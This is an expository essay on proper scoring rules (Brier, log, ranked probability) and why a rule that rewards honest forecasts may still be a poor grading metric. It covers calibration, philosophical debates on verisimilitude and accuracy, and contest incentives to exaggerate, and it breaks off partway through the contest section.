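# Why a good training signal for honest reports may be a poor evaluation metric

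## Scoring rules and their two jobs

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast based on what happened. Weather services, economists, psychologists and machine-learning developers use scoring rules for two jobs. The first is to give forecasters a reason to state what they actually believe, and the second is to measure how good their forecasts were.

A single formula is often used both to encourage honest reports and to grade them, and much of the literature switches between these jobs without comment. But a rule that gives people a perfect incentive to be honest can still produce grades that mislead readers, and a sensible-looking grading scale can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. The same distinction applies in machine learning, where a *training signal* is a score that developers use to change a model's behaviour and an *evaluation metric* is a score that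 they read as a measurement of how good the model is.

Suppose a radio station asks a forecaster each evening for the chance of rain the next day. She holds some belief b, a number between 0 and 1, and announces a report q, which may or may not equal b. The next day brings rain (x = 1) or stays dry (x = 0). Two formulas dominate practice:

- The **Brier score** is (q − x)², the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.
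- The **log score** is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened: ln q if it rains, ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. Higher is better. Its negative is the *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy.

If a forecaster reports a 0.7 chance of rain and it rains, the penalty is 0.09 under the Brier score and 0.36 under log loss. If the day stays dry, the penalties are 0.49 and 1.20.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score, calculated from her own belief, by reporting that belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a lower expected score. Economists use the wider term *incentive compatible* for any mechanism under which honest reporting is each participant's best strategy, given stated assumptions. *Measurement integrity*, the corresponding term for the second job, is the degree to which a mechanism's payments measure the quality of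 reports.

Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas are improper. One is the unsquared gap between q and x. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when she reports that rain is certain (q = 1). *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes the same problem in ordinary multiple-choice exams. A student who is 85% sure of an answer and one who is 51% sure tick the same box and get the same mark, while students who are 51% and 49% sure get opposite marks for nearly identical knowledge.

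Squaring the gap repairs this, and the proof is short. With belief b and report q, the forecaster's expected Brier score by her own lights is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q²
= b − 2bq + q²
= b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

The first term doesn't contain q, so her report can't change it. The second is zero when q = b and positive otherwise. Her honest report is therefore the unique best one for any b, regardless of where b came from or whether it is accurate.

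### Where the double use came from

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade forecasts, and he treated honest reporting as a condition that a good measure had to meet. Forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that the existing scores encouraged "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

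The log rule followed two years later. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) credits it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of propriety to the same paper. Interest then shifted towards belief. Leonard Savage's 1971 article was on the "elicitation" of personal probabilities, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) places it among the foundations of the theory of subjective probability. Someone eliciting a person's degrees of belief may have no interest in grading them.

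Savage, and John McCarthy before him, also showed that there are infinitely many proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) prove the general theorem that a rule is proper exactly when an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against her belief, forms a convex (bowl-shaped) curve. (Scores here count as rewards, so the Brier score takes a minus sign and its curve is −b(1 − b).) Each such curve yields a proper rule. The score for a reported probability q is the height of the curve's tangent at q, read at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief b who reports q therefore expects a score equal to the height of that tangent at b. Since the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, she does best by reporting q = b.

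Gneiting and Raftery write on their second page that scoring rules encourage assessors "to make careful assessments and to be honest" during elicitation, and that they measure forecast quality and rank competing procedures during evaluation. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) also describes the rules of the 1950s as built for both purposes.

Winkler argued in *Scoring Rules and the Evaluation of Probability Assessors* (1969) that a payoff can be used to keep an assessor honest or to evaluate the assessor, but that only the logarithmic payoff can do both. He attributed the conflict to the fact that the assessor reports a belief before the outcome is known, while the evaluator sees the report and the outcome but not the belief.

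Bickel connects the exception for the log rule to the likelihood principle, the view that once the outcome is known, only the probability given to that outcome should count. With more than two possible answers, the log rule is the only proper rule that scores forecasts this way. A forecaster's total log score over a season is the logarithm of the probability that her forecasts jointly gave to that season's weather, so the difference between two forecasters' totals is the weight of evidence that a Bayesian would use to choose between them. This gives an evaluator a good reason to like the log rule, but it doesn't remove the difference in position that Winkler pointed to.

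### Belief, chance and outcome

A report can agree or disagree with three things: the forecaster's belief (b), the best probability that the available evidence supports (p), and the outcome (x). *Honesty* is the report's agreement with the belief, and *accuracy* is its agreement with the facts.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made a similar distinction for meteorologists. He called the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment "consistency" and the match between forecast and observation "quality". He separated both from "value", the benefit people get from acting on the forecast. His list leaves out p, which is reasonable because nobody observes it.

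Let p be 0.7. That is, on 70% of the days that follow an evening with these charts and readings, it rains. The Brier scores for four possible reports are:

| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected score at a true chance of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

If a forecaster knows that the chance of an event is 0.7 but reports 0.9, their expected Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 they would expect from reporting 0.7. In this case, the score both encourages honest reporting and gives the more accurate forecast the better grade.

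A forecaster who sincerely believes the probability is 0.2, and reports it, does exactly what the rule encourages. She expects to average 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and by her own reckoning no other report would do better. In fact she will average 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing would get by saying 0.5 every evening. If she had copied 0.7 from a rival station without believing it, she would have averaged 0.21. A Brier score is therefore not evidence of whether a forecaster is sincere. Propriety gives her a reason to report what she believes, but her score depends on how much she knows.

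Scores for a single day are more misleading. If the day stays dry, the best possible forecast, 0.7, scores 0.49, an uninformed forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a badly mistaken forecast of 0.2 gets the best score in the table, 0.04. The forecaster who said 0.7 made no mistake, because three in ten such days are dry.

Some philosophers would accept that last ranking as it stands. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce contrasts the scoring rule an economist uses to dock a meteorologist's pay for bad predictions with one that a third party uses to judge opinions. He argues that people do not choose what to believe in order to minimise a penalty, so in the second case the formula provides no incentive and serves only to assess the belief. The target is the truth-value, 1 or 0, so on a dry day a credence of 0.2 in rain was closer to the truth than a credence of 0.7. This is a coherent thing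 to measure, but it concerns one opinion on one day, which is not what a radio station wants to know when deciding whom to employ.

### What a long average measures

The algebra that proved the Brier score proper works just as well with the true chance p in place of the belief b:

**expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The first term is the unpredictability of the weather, which is 0.21 when p is 0.7 and is the same for every forecaster. The second is the error the forecaster adds, measured as the squared distance between her report and the true chance.

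This gives the best case for using a proper rule as a metric. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the first term is the same for both, so the difference between their expected scores is exactly the difference between their average squared distances from the true chances. With enough days, the average score therefore ranks forecasters by how close they were to the true chances, even though the evaluator observes only whether it rained. This is a large part of why the two jobs look like one. The penalty for misreporting, (q − b)², and the penalty for being wrong, (q − p)², are the same formula with different targets.

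Bickel shows how easily one target can replace the other. He splits a student's expected score into a part for "care", which grows as the student's beliefs get sharper, and a part for "honesty", which is lost when the answer departs from the belief. Both parts are measured against the student's own beliefs, so a student who is certain of a wrong answer and reports that certainty has the best possible expected score on both, but scores badly when the exam is graded.

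When developers train a model, there may be no separate belief to elicit. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) note in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that a strictly proper rule gives its best expected score only when the model's distribution matches the true distribution of the data, so minimising the average score over many examples pushes the model towards that distribution. Training therefore compares the model directly with the true distribution p, or at least with p as the training data represent it.

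Brier's original paper includes a small example of the identity. He scored ten actual forecasts, three of them for occasions when it rained. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those used here. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, which is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is twice the squared distance between 0.2 and 0.3. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they gave rain a higher probability on the days it rained.

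That gain comes from *discrimination*, which is how well reports separate events that happen from those that don't. *Calibration* is a different property, which requires that a fraction p of the events given probability p happen. Suppose it rains on 140 of 200 days. The barometer is falling the evening before 100 of the 200 days, and it rains on 90 of those 100. It rains on 50 of the other 100.

- Forecaster A ignores the barometer and says 0.7 every day. It rains on 70% of days, so A is perfectly calibrated, with no discrimination. Brier score: 0.21.
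- Forecaster B reads the barometer and says 0.9 or 0.5. B is also perfectly calibrated, and discriminates. Brier score: 0.17.
- Forecaster C reads the barometer and overreacts, saying 1.0 or 0.3. C separates the days as well as B does but is miscalibrated. Brier score: 0.195.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. C's gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 over equal halves, so C's ECE is 0.15. A and B both score a perfect zero, so A beats C on ECE even though C has the better Brier score. A forecaster rewarded only for a low ECE would gain nothing by looking at the barometer.

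Brier compared stated and observed probabilities for 85 rain forecasts and found that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were unless one also knew how often they fell into the extreme classes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. C is sharper than B, but its extra sharpness is unwarranted.

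The example also shows that the "true chance" depends on whose evidence sets the standard. The best available probability is 0.7 every day for someone without a barometer, and 0.9 or 0.5 for someone with one. Measured against the probabilities based on the barometer, A is off by 0.2 every day. The identity then gives 0.17 for unpredictable weather plus 0.04 for forecaster's error, which adds up to the same score as before, 0.21. Changing the standard changes how the score is split between these two parts, but it doesn't change the ranking of forecasters.

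### What the ranking needs

The argument for proper rules as metrics goes through only under certain conditions, and they are easy to lose in practice.

**The same questions.** If two forecasters face different questions, the p(1 − p) terms no longer cancel. Our forecaster, who correctly says 0.7, averages 0.21. A colleague in the desert, where the chance of rain is 0.02 every day, can say 0.1 every day, five times too high, and still get a better average of 0.026. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of situations confuses forecasting skill with how predictable the events were, and adjusting for difficulty is a separate problem.

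The identity is about expected scores, and actual averages vary around them, so comparing forecasters takes many outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% each day, the ideal forecaster reports 0.7, and an ignorant forecaster reports 0.5. The ideal forecaster comes out ahead only if it rains on more than 60% of the days. Over ten independent days, there is a 65% chance of that, a 20% chance of a tie, and a 15% chance that the ignorant forecaster wins. Over a hundred days, the chance that the ideal forecaster fails to come out ahead drops to about 2%. Comparing forecasters who are closer in skill takes far more days.

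The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. Bickel points out that the quadratic and log rules both stop being strictly proper when students are risk averse about their marks. He thinks the effect is small if no single question carries much weight, and estimates that students would then shift their reported probabilities by no more than 0.03, which is probably a smaller difference than they can detect in their own beliefs. Competition can distort reports more, because a forecaster who wants to finish first may gain by exaggerating, as Witkowski and colleagues explain. In both cases the score still measures the quality of the report, but the report no longer matches what the forecaster believes.

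A related assumption is that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reports that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most work since has taken it for granted. The assumption is safe for rain forecasts but much less safe for a widely read forecast of a bank run, which can help cause one.

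Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but two such rules can rank a pair of wrong reports differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the reports are 0.9 and 0.45. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.27, and lower is better, so 0.9 ranks first. Their expected log losses, where lower is also better, are 0.76 and 0.74, so 0.45 ranks first. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) makes the general point that properness guarantees truthful reports beforehand and the best score for the exact prediction afterwards, but does not determine how to rank imprecise predictions. Nearly every real forecast is imprecise, so ranking such predictions is most of what people need a metric for.

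The Brier score and log loss differ most for rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.01 and another gave it 0.001, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* treats the choice between the two rules as a value judgment, because choosing the log rule means deciding that 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different probabilities. Savage showed that for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is, up to scaling, the only proper rule that penalizes reporting q when the truth is p as much as reporting p when the truth is q. Under the log rule, reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 adds 0.15 to the expected loss, while reporting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 adds 0.12.

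How much this matters in practice depends on the setting. Bickel examined five years of midterm exams at Stanford, where students assigned a probability to each possible answer and were marked by the log rule. Under the quadratic rule (the Brier score reversed so that higher is better), about 10% of the students would have dropped roughly 7.5% in rank. On a typical question, about 6% of all the students would have scored below a classmate who had put less probability on the correct answer.

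For example, on a question with four options, one student might put 0.40 on the right answer and 0.60 on a single wrong one, while another puts 0.27 on the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Their Brier scores, summed over the four options, are 0.72 and 0.71. Lower is better, so the second student scores slightly better despite giving the right answer less probability. Both rules also treat the wrong options as interchangeable. Hilfiker and colleagues object to this because some wrong answers are much nearer the truth than others.

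## Scoring a near miss

Suppose a river can be low, medium or high tomorrow, and it turns out to be low. One forecaster gave those three levels probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and another gave them (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both put half of their probability on a wrong level, and although that level was one step from the truth for the first forecaster and two steps for the second, both get a Brier score of 0.5, summed over the three outcomes, and a log loss of 0.69.

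Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets as an example. There are eight, and someone convinced there are nine seems much better off than someone convinced there are nine billion, although both are certain of a falsehood.

The *ranked probability score* is a proper rule that takes account of order. Douven's *Scoring in Context* traces it to a 1969 paper by Epstein and credits Murphy with proving in the same year that it is strictly proper. In the river case, the rule uses the cumulative probabilities a forecaster gives to two yes-or-no questions, whether the river will be at most low and whether it will be at most middling, and adds up the squared errors. (Douven also divides by the number of questions, which doesn't change any ranking.) When the river is low, both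 answers are yes. The first forecaster's cumulative probabilities are 0.5 and 1, so she scores 0.25. The second forecaster's are 0.5 and 0.5, so he scores 0.5. The rule is proper because each part is a Brier score on a yes-or-no question.

A proper score that takes closeness into account can still penalize equally close reports differently. Suppose the river turns out middling, so that the right answers are no and yes. The reports (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0) both put all of their probability exactly one step from the truth, but the first gets a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the second gets a penalty of 1 + 0 = 1.

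### Proximity and propriety

Oddie (2016), in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, proved that this is not peculiar to one formula. He compared two research programmes. The first, which goes back to Karl Popper, is about when one false theory is closer to the truth than another. The second, inspired by Carl Hempel, is about how to measure the accuracy of *credences*, or degrees of belief. Several philosophers had hoped to combine the two, since both are about accuracy.

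Oddie takes a principle from the first programme: a claim that leaves several possibilities open is never closer to the truth than the closest of those possibilities. Every account of truthlikeness he surveys satisfies this principle, which he then restates for credences. Let D(P) be the inaccuracy of a set of credences P, measured against the true complete answer to some question.

- **Weak Proximity.** Suppose P gives positive credence to all the answers in a set A and to no others, and C is one of the answers in A closest to the truth. Then D(certainty in C) ≤ D(P).
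- **Substitution.** Suppose P gives some credence to one answer and none to a second, and P′ is the same except that the second answer has taken over the credence of the first. If the two answers are equally close to the truth, D(P′) = D(P). If the second is closer, D(P′) < D(P).
- **Weak Propriety.** For every P and Q, the inaccuracy that P expects of itself is no greater than the inaccuracy that P expects of Q.

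Oddie calls the first two together *Strict Proximity*. The third is the familiar condition with ties allowed. The river example breaks Weak Proximity. When the truth is middling, low is one of the closest answers in the set {low, high}, so moving everything onto low shouldn't make the score worse.

His own example is a weather question with four complete answers: hot and rainy, hot and dry, cold and rainy, cold and dry. The distance between two answers is the number of factors on which they differ. If the truth is hot and rainy, hot and dry is one step away, cold and rainy is one step away, and cold and dry is two steps away.

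A person with credences in the four complete answers also has credences in every claim built from them, such as "it will be hot" or "it will be hot or rainy". There are fifteen such claims, including the trivial one that rules nothing out. Joyce suggested in 1998 that a measure that depends only on truth-values could capture closeness through these other claims. For example, Kepler and Copernicus were both wrong about the shape of the earth's orbit, but Kepler's belief that it is an ellipse came with many more true beliefs than Copernicus's belief that it is a circle.

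The count doesn't support this. If it is hot and rainy, someone certain of hot and dry and someone certain of cold and dry are each wrong about eight of the fifteen claims. The second person is right about some odd claims, such as "it will be rainy if and only if it is hot". Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had proposed giving some claims more weight than others. If only "hot", "rainy" and their negations count, with equal weights that sum to 1, certainty in hot and dry has an inaccuracy of 1/2 and certainty in cold and dry has an inaccuracy of 1. So weights can correctly rank people who are certain of a single answer, but Oddie's theorem is about people who spread their credence over several.

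### The proof

Let d(p, 1) be the penalty for credence p in a true claim and d(p, 0) the penalty for credence p in a false one. Oddie assumes that d(p, 1) falls and d(p, 0) rises as p increases. Credence p in a claim must receive the same penalty as credence 1 − p in its negation. The penalty runs from 0 to 1, and total inaccuracy is a weighted sum of the penalties on all the claims. No weight is negative, and at least one claim other than the trivial one has positive weight.

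The first step is to bound the penalty for a credence of 1/2, which Oddie calls i. This penalty is the same whether the claim is true or false, so someone who is 50% confident expects a penalty of i if she reports honestly. If she reports 0, she has an even chance of a penalty of 1 or 0, so her expected penalty is 1/2. Propriety therefore requires i ≤ 1/2.

Equality is impossible too. If i were 1/2, propriety at 50% would require d(q, 1) + d(q, 0) ≥ 1 for every report q. Someone with credence p can report 0 and expect a penalty of p, so propriety also requires p·d(p, 1) + (1 − p)·d(p, 0) ≤ p. Dividing this by p and combining it with the first inequality gives ((1 − p)/p)·d(p, 0) ≤ d(p, 0). For any p between 0 and 1/2, the fraction is greater than 1 and d(p, 0) is positive, so this is false. Hence i < 1/2, which means two half-errors always receive a smaller total penalty than one full error.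 For the Brier score, i is 1/4.

Now fix the weights in advance, regardless of which answer is true. Oddie requires equal weights for claims that occupy equivalent places in the space of answers. That leaves four weights that matter: *a* for each complete answer, *b* for "hot", "rainy" and their negations, *c* for "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation, and *e* for each claim that rules out just one complete answer. When it is in fact hot and rainy, the inaccuracy of three sets of credences is the sum along each row, with each entry multiplied by its weight:

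| Credences | a | b | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of hot and dry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half hot and dry, half cold and rainy | 1 + 2i | 4i | 2 | 1 + 2i |
| Half hot and dry, half cold and dry | 1 + 2i | 2 + 2i | 2i | 1 + 2i |

Hot and dry is among the closest answers in the second row, so Weak Proximity requires the first row's total to be no greater than the second's. Subtracting one from the other gives

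(1 − 2i)(a + 2b + e) ≤ 0.

Since i < 1/2, the first bracket is positive, and no weight is negative, so a, b and e must all be zero. That leaves c as the only weight that matters. The first row then totals 2c and the third totals 2ic, which is smaller. This contradicts Weak Proximity, which requires the first row's total to be no greater than the third's because hot and dry is also the closest answer in the third row.

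In the second case, the weights depend on the truth. Claims equally close to the actual weather get equal weights, and closer claims get strictly larger ones. Oddie compares the first two rows again. By Substitution, "hot" is as close to the truth as "rainy", "dry" is as close as "cold", and so on, so the claims in each pair have equal weights. The comparison then forces the weights on "hot" and "dry", among others, to be zero. But "hot" is closer to the truth than "dry", so its weight must be larger, which is another contradiction. This part of the proof needs Strict Proximity.

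Oddie considers dropping some of his assumptions. If penalties are unbounded, as under the log rule, certainty in a falsehood generally gets an infinite penalty however close the falsehood is to the truth, and he shows that the one exception breaks Proximity in another way. Dropping the weighted sum is logically more promising. He leaves open whether a non-additive measure could satisfy both principles, though he thinks the prospects are poor.

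The theorem therefore excludes a specific class of measures, but proper rules can still take distance into account, as the ranked probability score does. It leaves open whether Weak Proximity is a fair test of whether a rule rewards closeness.

### Rejecting Proximity

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, says it isn't. He came to the issue through a different criticism of the Brier score, by Don Fallis and Peter Lewis. They hold that moving probability from a false hypothesis to the others, in proportion to what each already had, always improves credences. This happens when an experiment eliminates a false hypothesis and provides no other information.

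Suppose there are three hypotheses, the first is true, and a scientist's credences are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). An experiment rules out the third, and her credences become (1/3, 2/3, 0). She has discarded a falsehood and become more confident of the truth, yet her Brier score worsens, rising from 0.875 to 0.889, because her credence in the remaining false hypothesis has also grown. Fallis and Lewis ask what could be epistemically bad about such an experiment, and they prefer the log rule, under which such a change always improves the score.

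Dunn accepts that one can ask, from an outside perspective, whether her credences in fact became more accurate, and that a measure of accuracy should give the correct result. He doesn't rely on the possible reply that she expected the experiment to help and was merely unlucky.

His answer is a counterexample. Let A, B and C all be true. Someone gives 0.8 to the hypothesis that A is false while B and C are true, and 0.19 to the hypothesis that only A is true. Nearly all of the rest is spread over the other hypotheses on which A is true. Her credences in A, B and C are 0.2, 0.81 and 0.81. She then learns that A is true. This rules out her favourite hypothesis, which was false but mostly right, and most of its probability goes to one that is mostly wrong. Her credences become 1, 0.03 and 0.03, so she is now right about A but badly wrong about B and C. The log rule applied to the hypotheses still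 gives her a better score than before, because her credence in the true hypothesis has risen from 0.003 to about 0.015.

This is a good reply to the general principle, but it also counts against using the ordinary Brier score. If B is false instead, the same update improves her credence in two of the three truths. The Brier score over the complete hypotheses gives the same numbers as before, so it still counts the update as a loss. Dunn concludes that we should score credences in individual claims with a strictly proper rule, and give more weight to the claims that matter to the person or to whoever is assessing her. If A, B and C carry most of the weight, this method scores both of his cases correctly.

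These weighted rules still violate Proximity, and Dunn accepts that. For example, a forecaster might be sure that it won't be both rainy and windy, and give a probability of a third each to rain only, wind only and neither. It turns out to be both. Proximity requires that she do no worse by becoming certain of rain only, but her Brier score on rain and wind would rise from 8/9 to 1, which is worse. Dunn thinks this is correct, because she has overcommitted to one specific falsehood. He compares her with someone who believes a false theory outright instead of suspending judgment between several.

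The comparison has some force, but Dunn has to add to it. In the original three-hypothesis case, one can stipulate that neither false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other. The Brier score still violates Fallis and Lewis's principle there, so Dunn has to say that too much credence went to a single falsehood. Scoring rules differ on how much is too much. The log rule, applied to each hypothesis as a separate yes-or-no claim, counts the change from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) as an improvement, but not the change from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.75, 0). Dunn acknowledges that he has no argument for drawing the line in one place rather than another.

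### What a proper rule can capture

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, agrees that Oddie's condition is too strong. In her view, it assumes that accuracy can depend only on how much credence the truth gets and how far the remaining credence is from the truth. Someone who values closeness can also care how evenly the mistaken credence is spread. A minimal condition would be that closer credences are more accurate *other things being equal*.

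She proves that proper rules can meet conditions of this kind. For numbers of planets, the claims that get weight are "there is at most one planet", "there are at most two planets" and so on. With squared errors, this gives the ranked probability score up to scaling. If two people's credences differ only by a swap between two possibilities on the same side of the truth, the person with the larger credence in the closer one is more accurate.

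Without the restriction to one side of the truth, credences that are further from the truth can get a better score. Suppose there could be one to five planets, and there are three. One person gives 0.9 to one planet and 0.1 to two. Another gives 0.9 to one planet and 0.1 to five. The first person's credences are closer to the truth, because two is one step away and five is two steps away. But the sum of squared errors on the "at most" claims is 1.81 for the first person and 1.64 for the second. The first person's mistakes are all in the same direction, so they add up on the same false claims, and squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. Schoenfield gives an example with the same structure.

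Under the weighted Brier rules she considers, whoever is closer to the truth is more accurate, as long as the people compared have the same credence in the truth and equally even credences in the false claims that count. The drawback is that evenness becomes part of accuracy and sometimes outweighs distance from the truth.

Schoenfield offers a practical reason for accepting that drawback. Suppose someone will bet on a false claim at odds picked at random from the whole range. If her credence in the claim is x, her expected loss is x²/2. If she has to divide a fixed total of credence between two false claims, her expected loss is smallest when she splits it equally. This is a reason to care about evenness if one will have to act on those credences, but it is less persuasive if one wants to know how far off a forecast was.

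The choice of claims to weight also matters. Using every claim of the form "there are between m and n planets", which might seem more natural, can give a near miss and a larger error the same score. If there could be one to four planets and there is one, certainty in three scores the same as certainty in four. This is because numbers in the middle of the range belong to more of these claims than numbers at the ends, so being wrong at the far end is penalized too little. Schoenfield replies that people who like these claims have slightly misidentified what they care about. That may be so, but then one has to know the distances first and choose the weights to fit them.

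Her proofs cover two kinds of distance and leave the general question open. McCutcheon (2023), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, answered it by showing that for any finite set of possibilities and any distances between them, some strictly proper rule rewards closeness in a precise sense. He treats each pair of possibilities as a single possibility, applies the log rule to the resulting coarser question, and adds up the scores, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. A forecaster thus gets partial credit for credence in near neighbours of the truth.

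If the river is low, and the weights are 1/2 for neighbours and 1/3 for the pair low and high, then (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.58 and (0.5, 0, 0.5) scores 0.69. McCutcheon's guarantee applies only if the person gives some credence to the truth. Also, when credence moves from a further possibility to a nearer one, the nearer one must not end up with more than the further one had at the start. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover Oddie's move of shifting all credence to the nearest falsehood. The rule is unbounded, and McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded one could give the same guarantee.

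### Why not give up propriety?

One could instead keep Proximity and drop propriety, but *accuracy-first* philosophers, including Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, have a strong reason not to. They want to derive the rules of rational belief from the value of accuracy alone, for example by showing that if credences break the laws of probability, some alternative is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Under an improper measure, a person can have credences that fit her evidence perfectly and still expect other credences to be more accurate. Since she values only accuracy, she ought to switch to those other credences even though she has learned nothing new.

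Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, quote Joyce's version of the argument, in which such credences "undermine their own adoption and use". Joyce's test case is a fair die, for which a credence of one sixth in each face is clearly reasonable. But if the penalty is the gap between credence and truth-value raised to some power, a person with those credences can expect them to be the most accurate only when the power is 2 (the Brier score).

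Douven proves that a squared-error rule is always improper if it weights each possibility by its distance from the truth in order to penalize distant mistakes more. In his example, a teacher's credences that a student will get an A, a B or a C are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Given these credences, the teacher would expect (0.146, 0.548, 0.306) to score better. After adopting those, the teacher would expect yet another set to score better, and after 442 steps the process settles at (0.083, 0.833, 0.083). Two colleagues who started with different credences end up at the same point, which depends only on the weights.

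Another of Pettigrew's arguments starts from calibration. Frank Ramsey said that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Pettigrew treats the closeness of a person's degrees of belief to their well-calibrated counterparts as one component of accuracy. Together with some further conditions, this leaves only strictly proper scoring rules.

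Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that both arguments rely on something besides accuracy. Joyce's relies on the value of coherence or self-trust, and Pettigrew's on the value of calibration. They illustrate the objection to Pettigrew with two mushrooms, only one of which is safe to eat. Bonnie has a credence of 0.5 that each is safe, so she is calibrated. Clyde has a credence of 0.9 for the safe one and 0.2 for the other. He is not calibrated, but he is closer to the truth about both.

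Their positive case comes from education. Teachers who care about accuracy use many marking schemes. Giving no marks for a wrong answer encourages guessing, so a medical school may prefer to subtract marks for errors. Some tests let students state their confidence and give larger rewards and penalties to those who are surer. By analogy, one could set the penalty for a credence as its distance from the truth raised to the power 3/2, 2 or 3. All three rules give perfect credences the best score and reward any increase in credence in a truth. But someone who believes a claim to degree 0.7 expects the best score from reporting about 0.84 when the power is 3/2 and about 0.60 when it is 3.

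This shows that "more credence in truths is better" isn't enough to single out proper rules, but it is weaker evidence that improper rules measure accuracy well. Marking schemes differ largely because teachers want to change how students behave, and a scheme that discourages guessing may do so by making the answers a worse guide to what students think. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that even when a student's knowledge is held fixed, we still have to choose how to score it. They are right, but someone who scores her own beliefs with the power 3/2 will still want to exaggerate them.

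Oddie's theorem does not rule out every score that satisfies Proximity, as the river example shows. Without squaring the errors, the ranked probability score is exactly the average number of steps between the forecast and the truth. When the river is low, (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.5 and (0.5, 0, 0.5) scores 1. When it is middling, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0) both score 1, as Proximity requires. Schoenfield proves that unsquared rules of this type always favour the closer credences when the credence in the truth is the same.

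The unsquared score does not encourage honest forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) expects 0.9 if she reports that belief but 0.7 if she says the river is certain to be middling. The squared version does encourage honesty, since she expects 0.45 from the honest report and 0.7 from the same false certainty, but unlike the unsquared score, it mixes distance with evenness.

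Douven points out that nobody has to use one rule for both purposes. An employer choosing between forecasters on their past record can grade them with an improper rule they didn't know about, since it can't have distorted forecasts they had already made. So if the employer wants to know how many steps off the forecasts were on average, the unsquared rule is the right one, as long as the forecasters were not trying to do well on it.

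## Forecasting contests with a prize for the best score

Contestants in a forecasting competition know the scoring rule before they forecast. The organisers usually choose a proper rule, add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, does this, and so did the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that named its top 2% "superforecasters". Witkowski and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, organisers rarely pay forecasters in proportion to a proper score. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to hand over.

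The organisers want honest forecasts, and they want to find the best forecaster. A prize for first place can fail at either.

### How the prize rewards exaggeration

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and her only rival believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance of the prize. She expects this misreport to worsen her Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.183.

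*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three contestants forecasting an event whose true chance is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice can't win, although she is exactly right, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She could win half the time by reporting 0 or 1.

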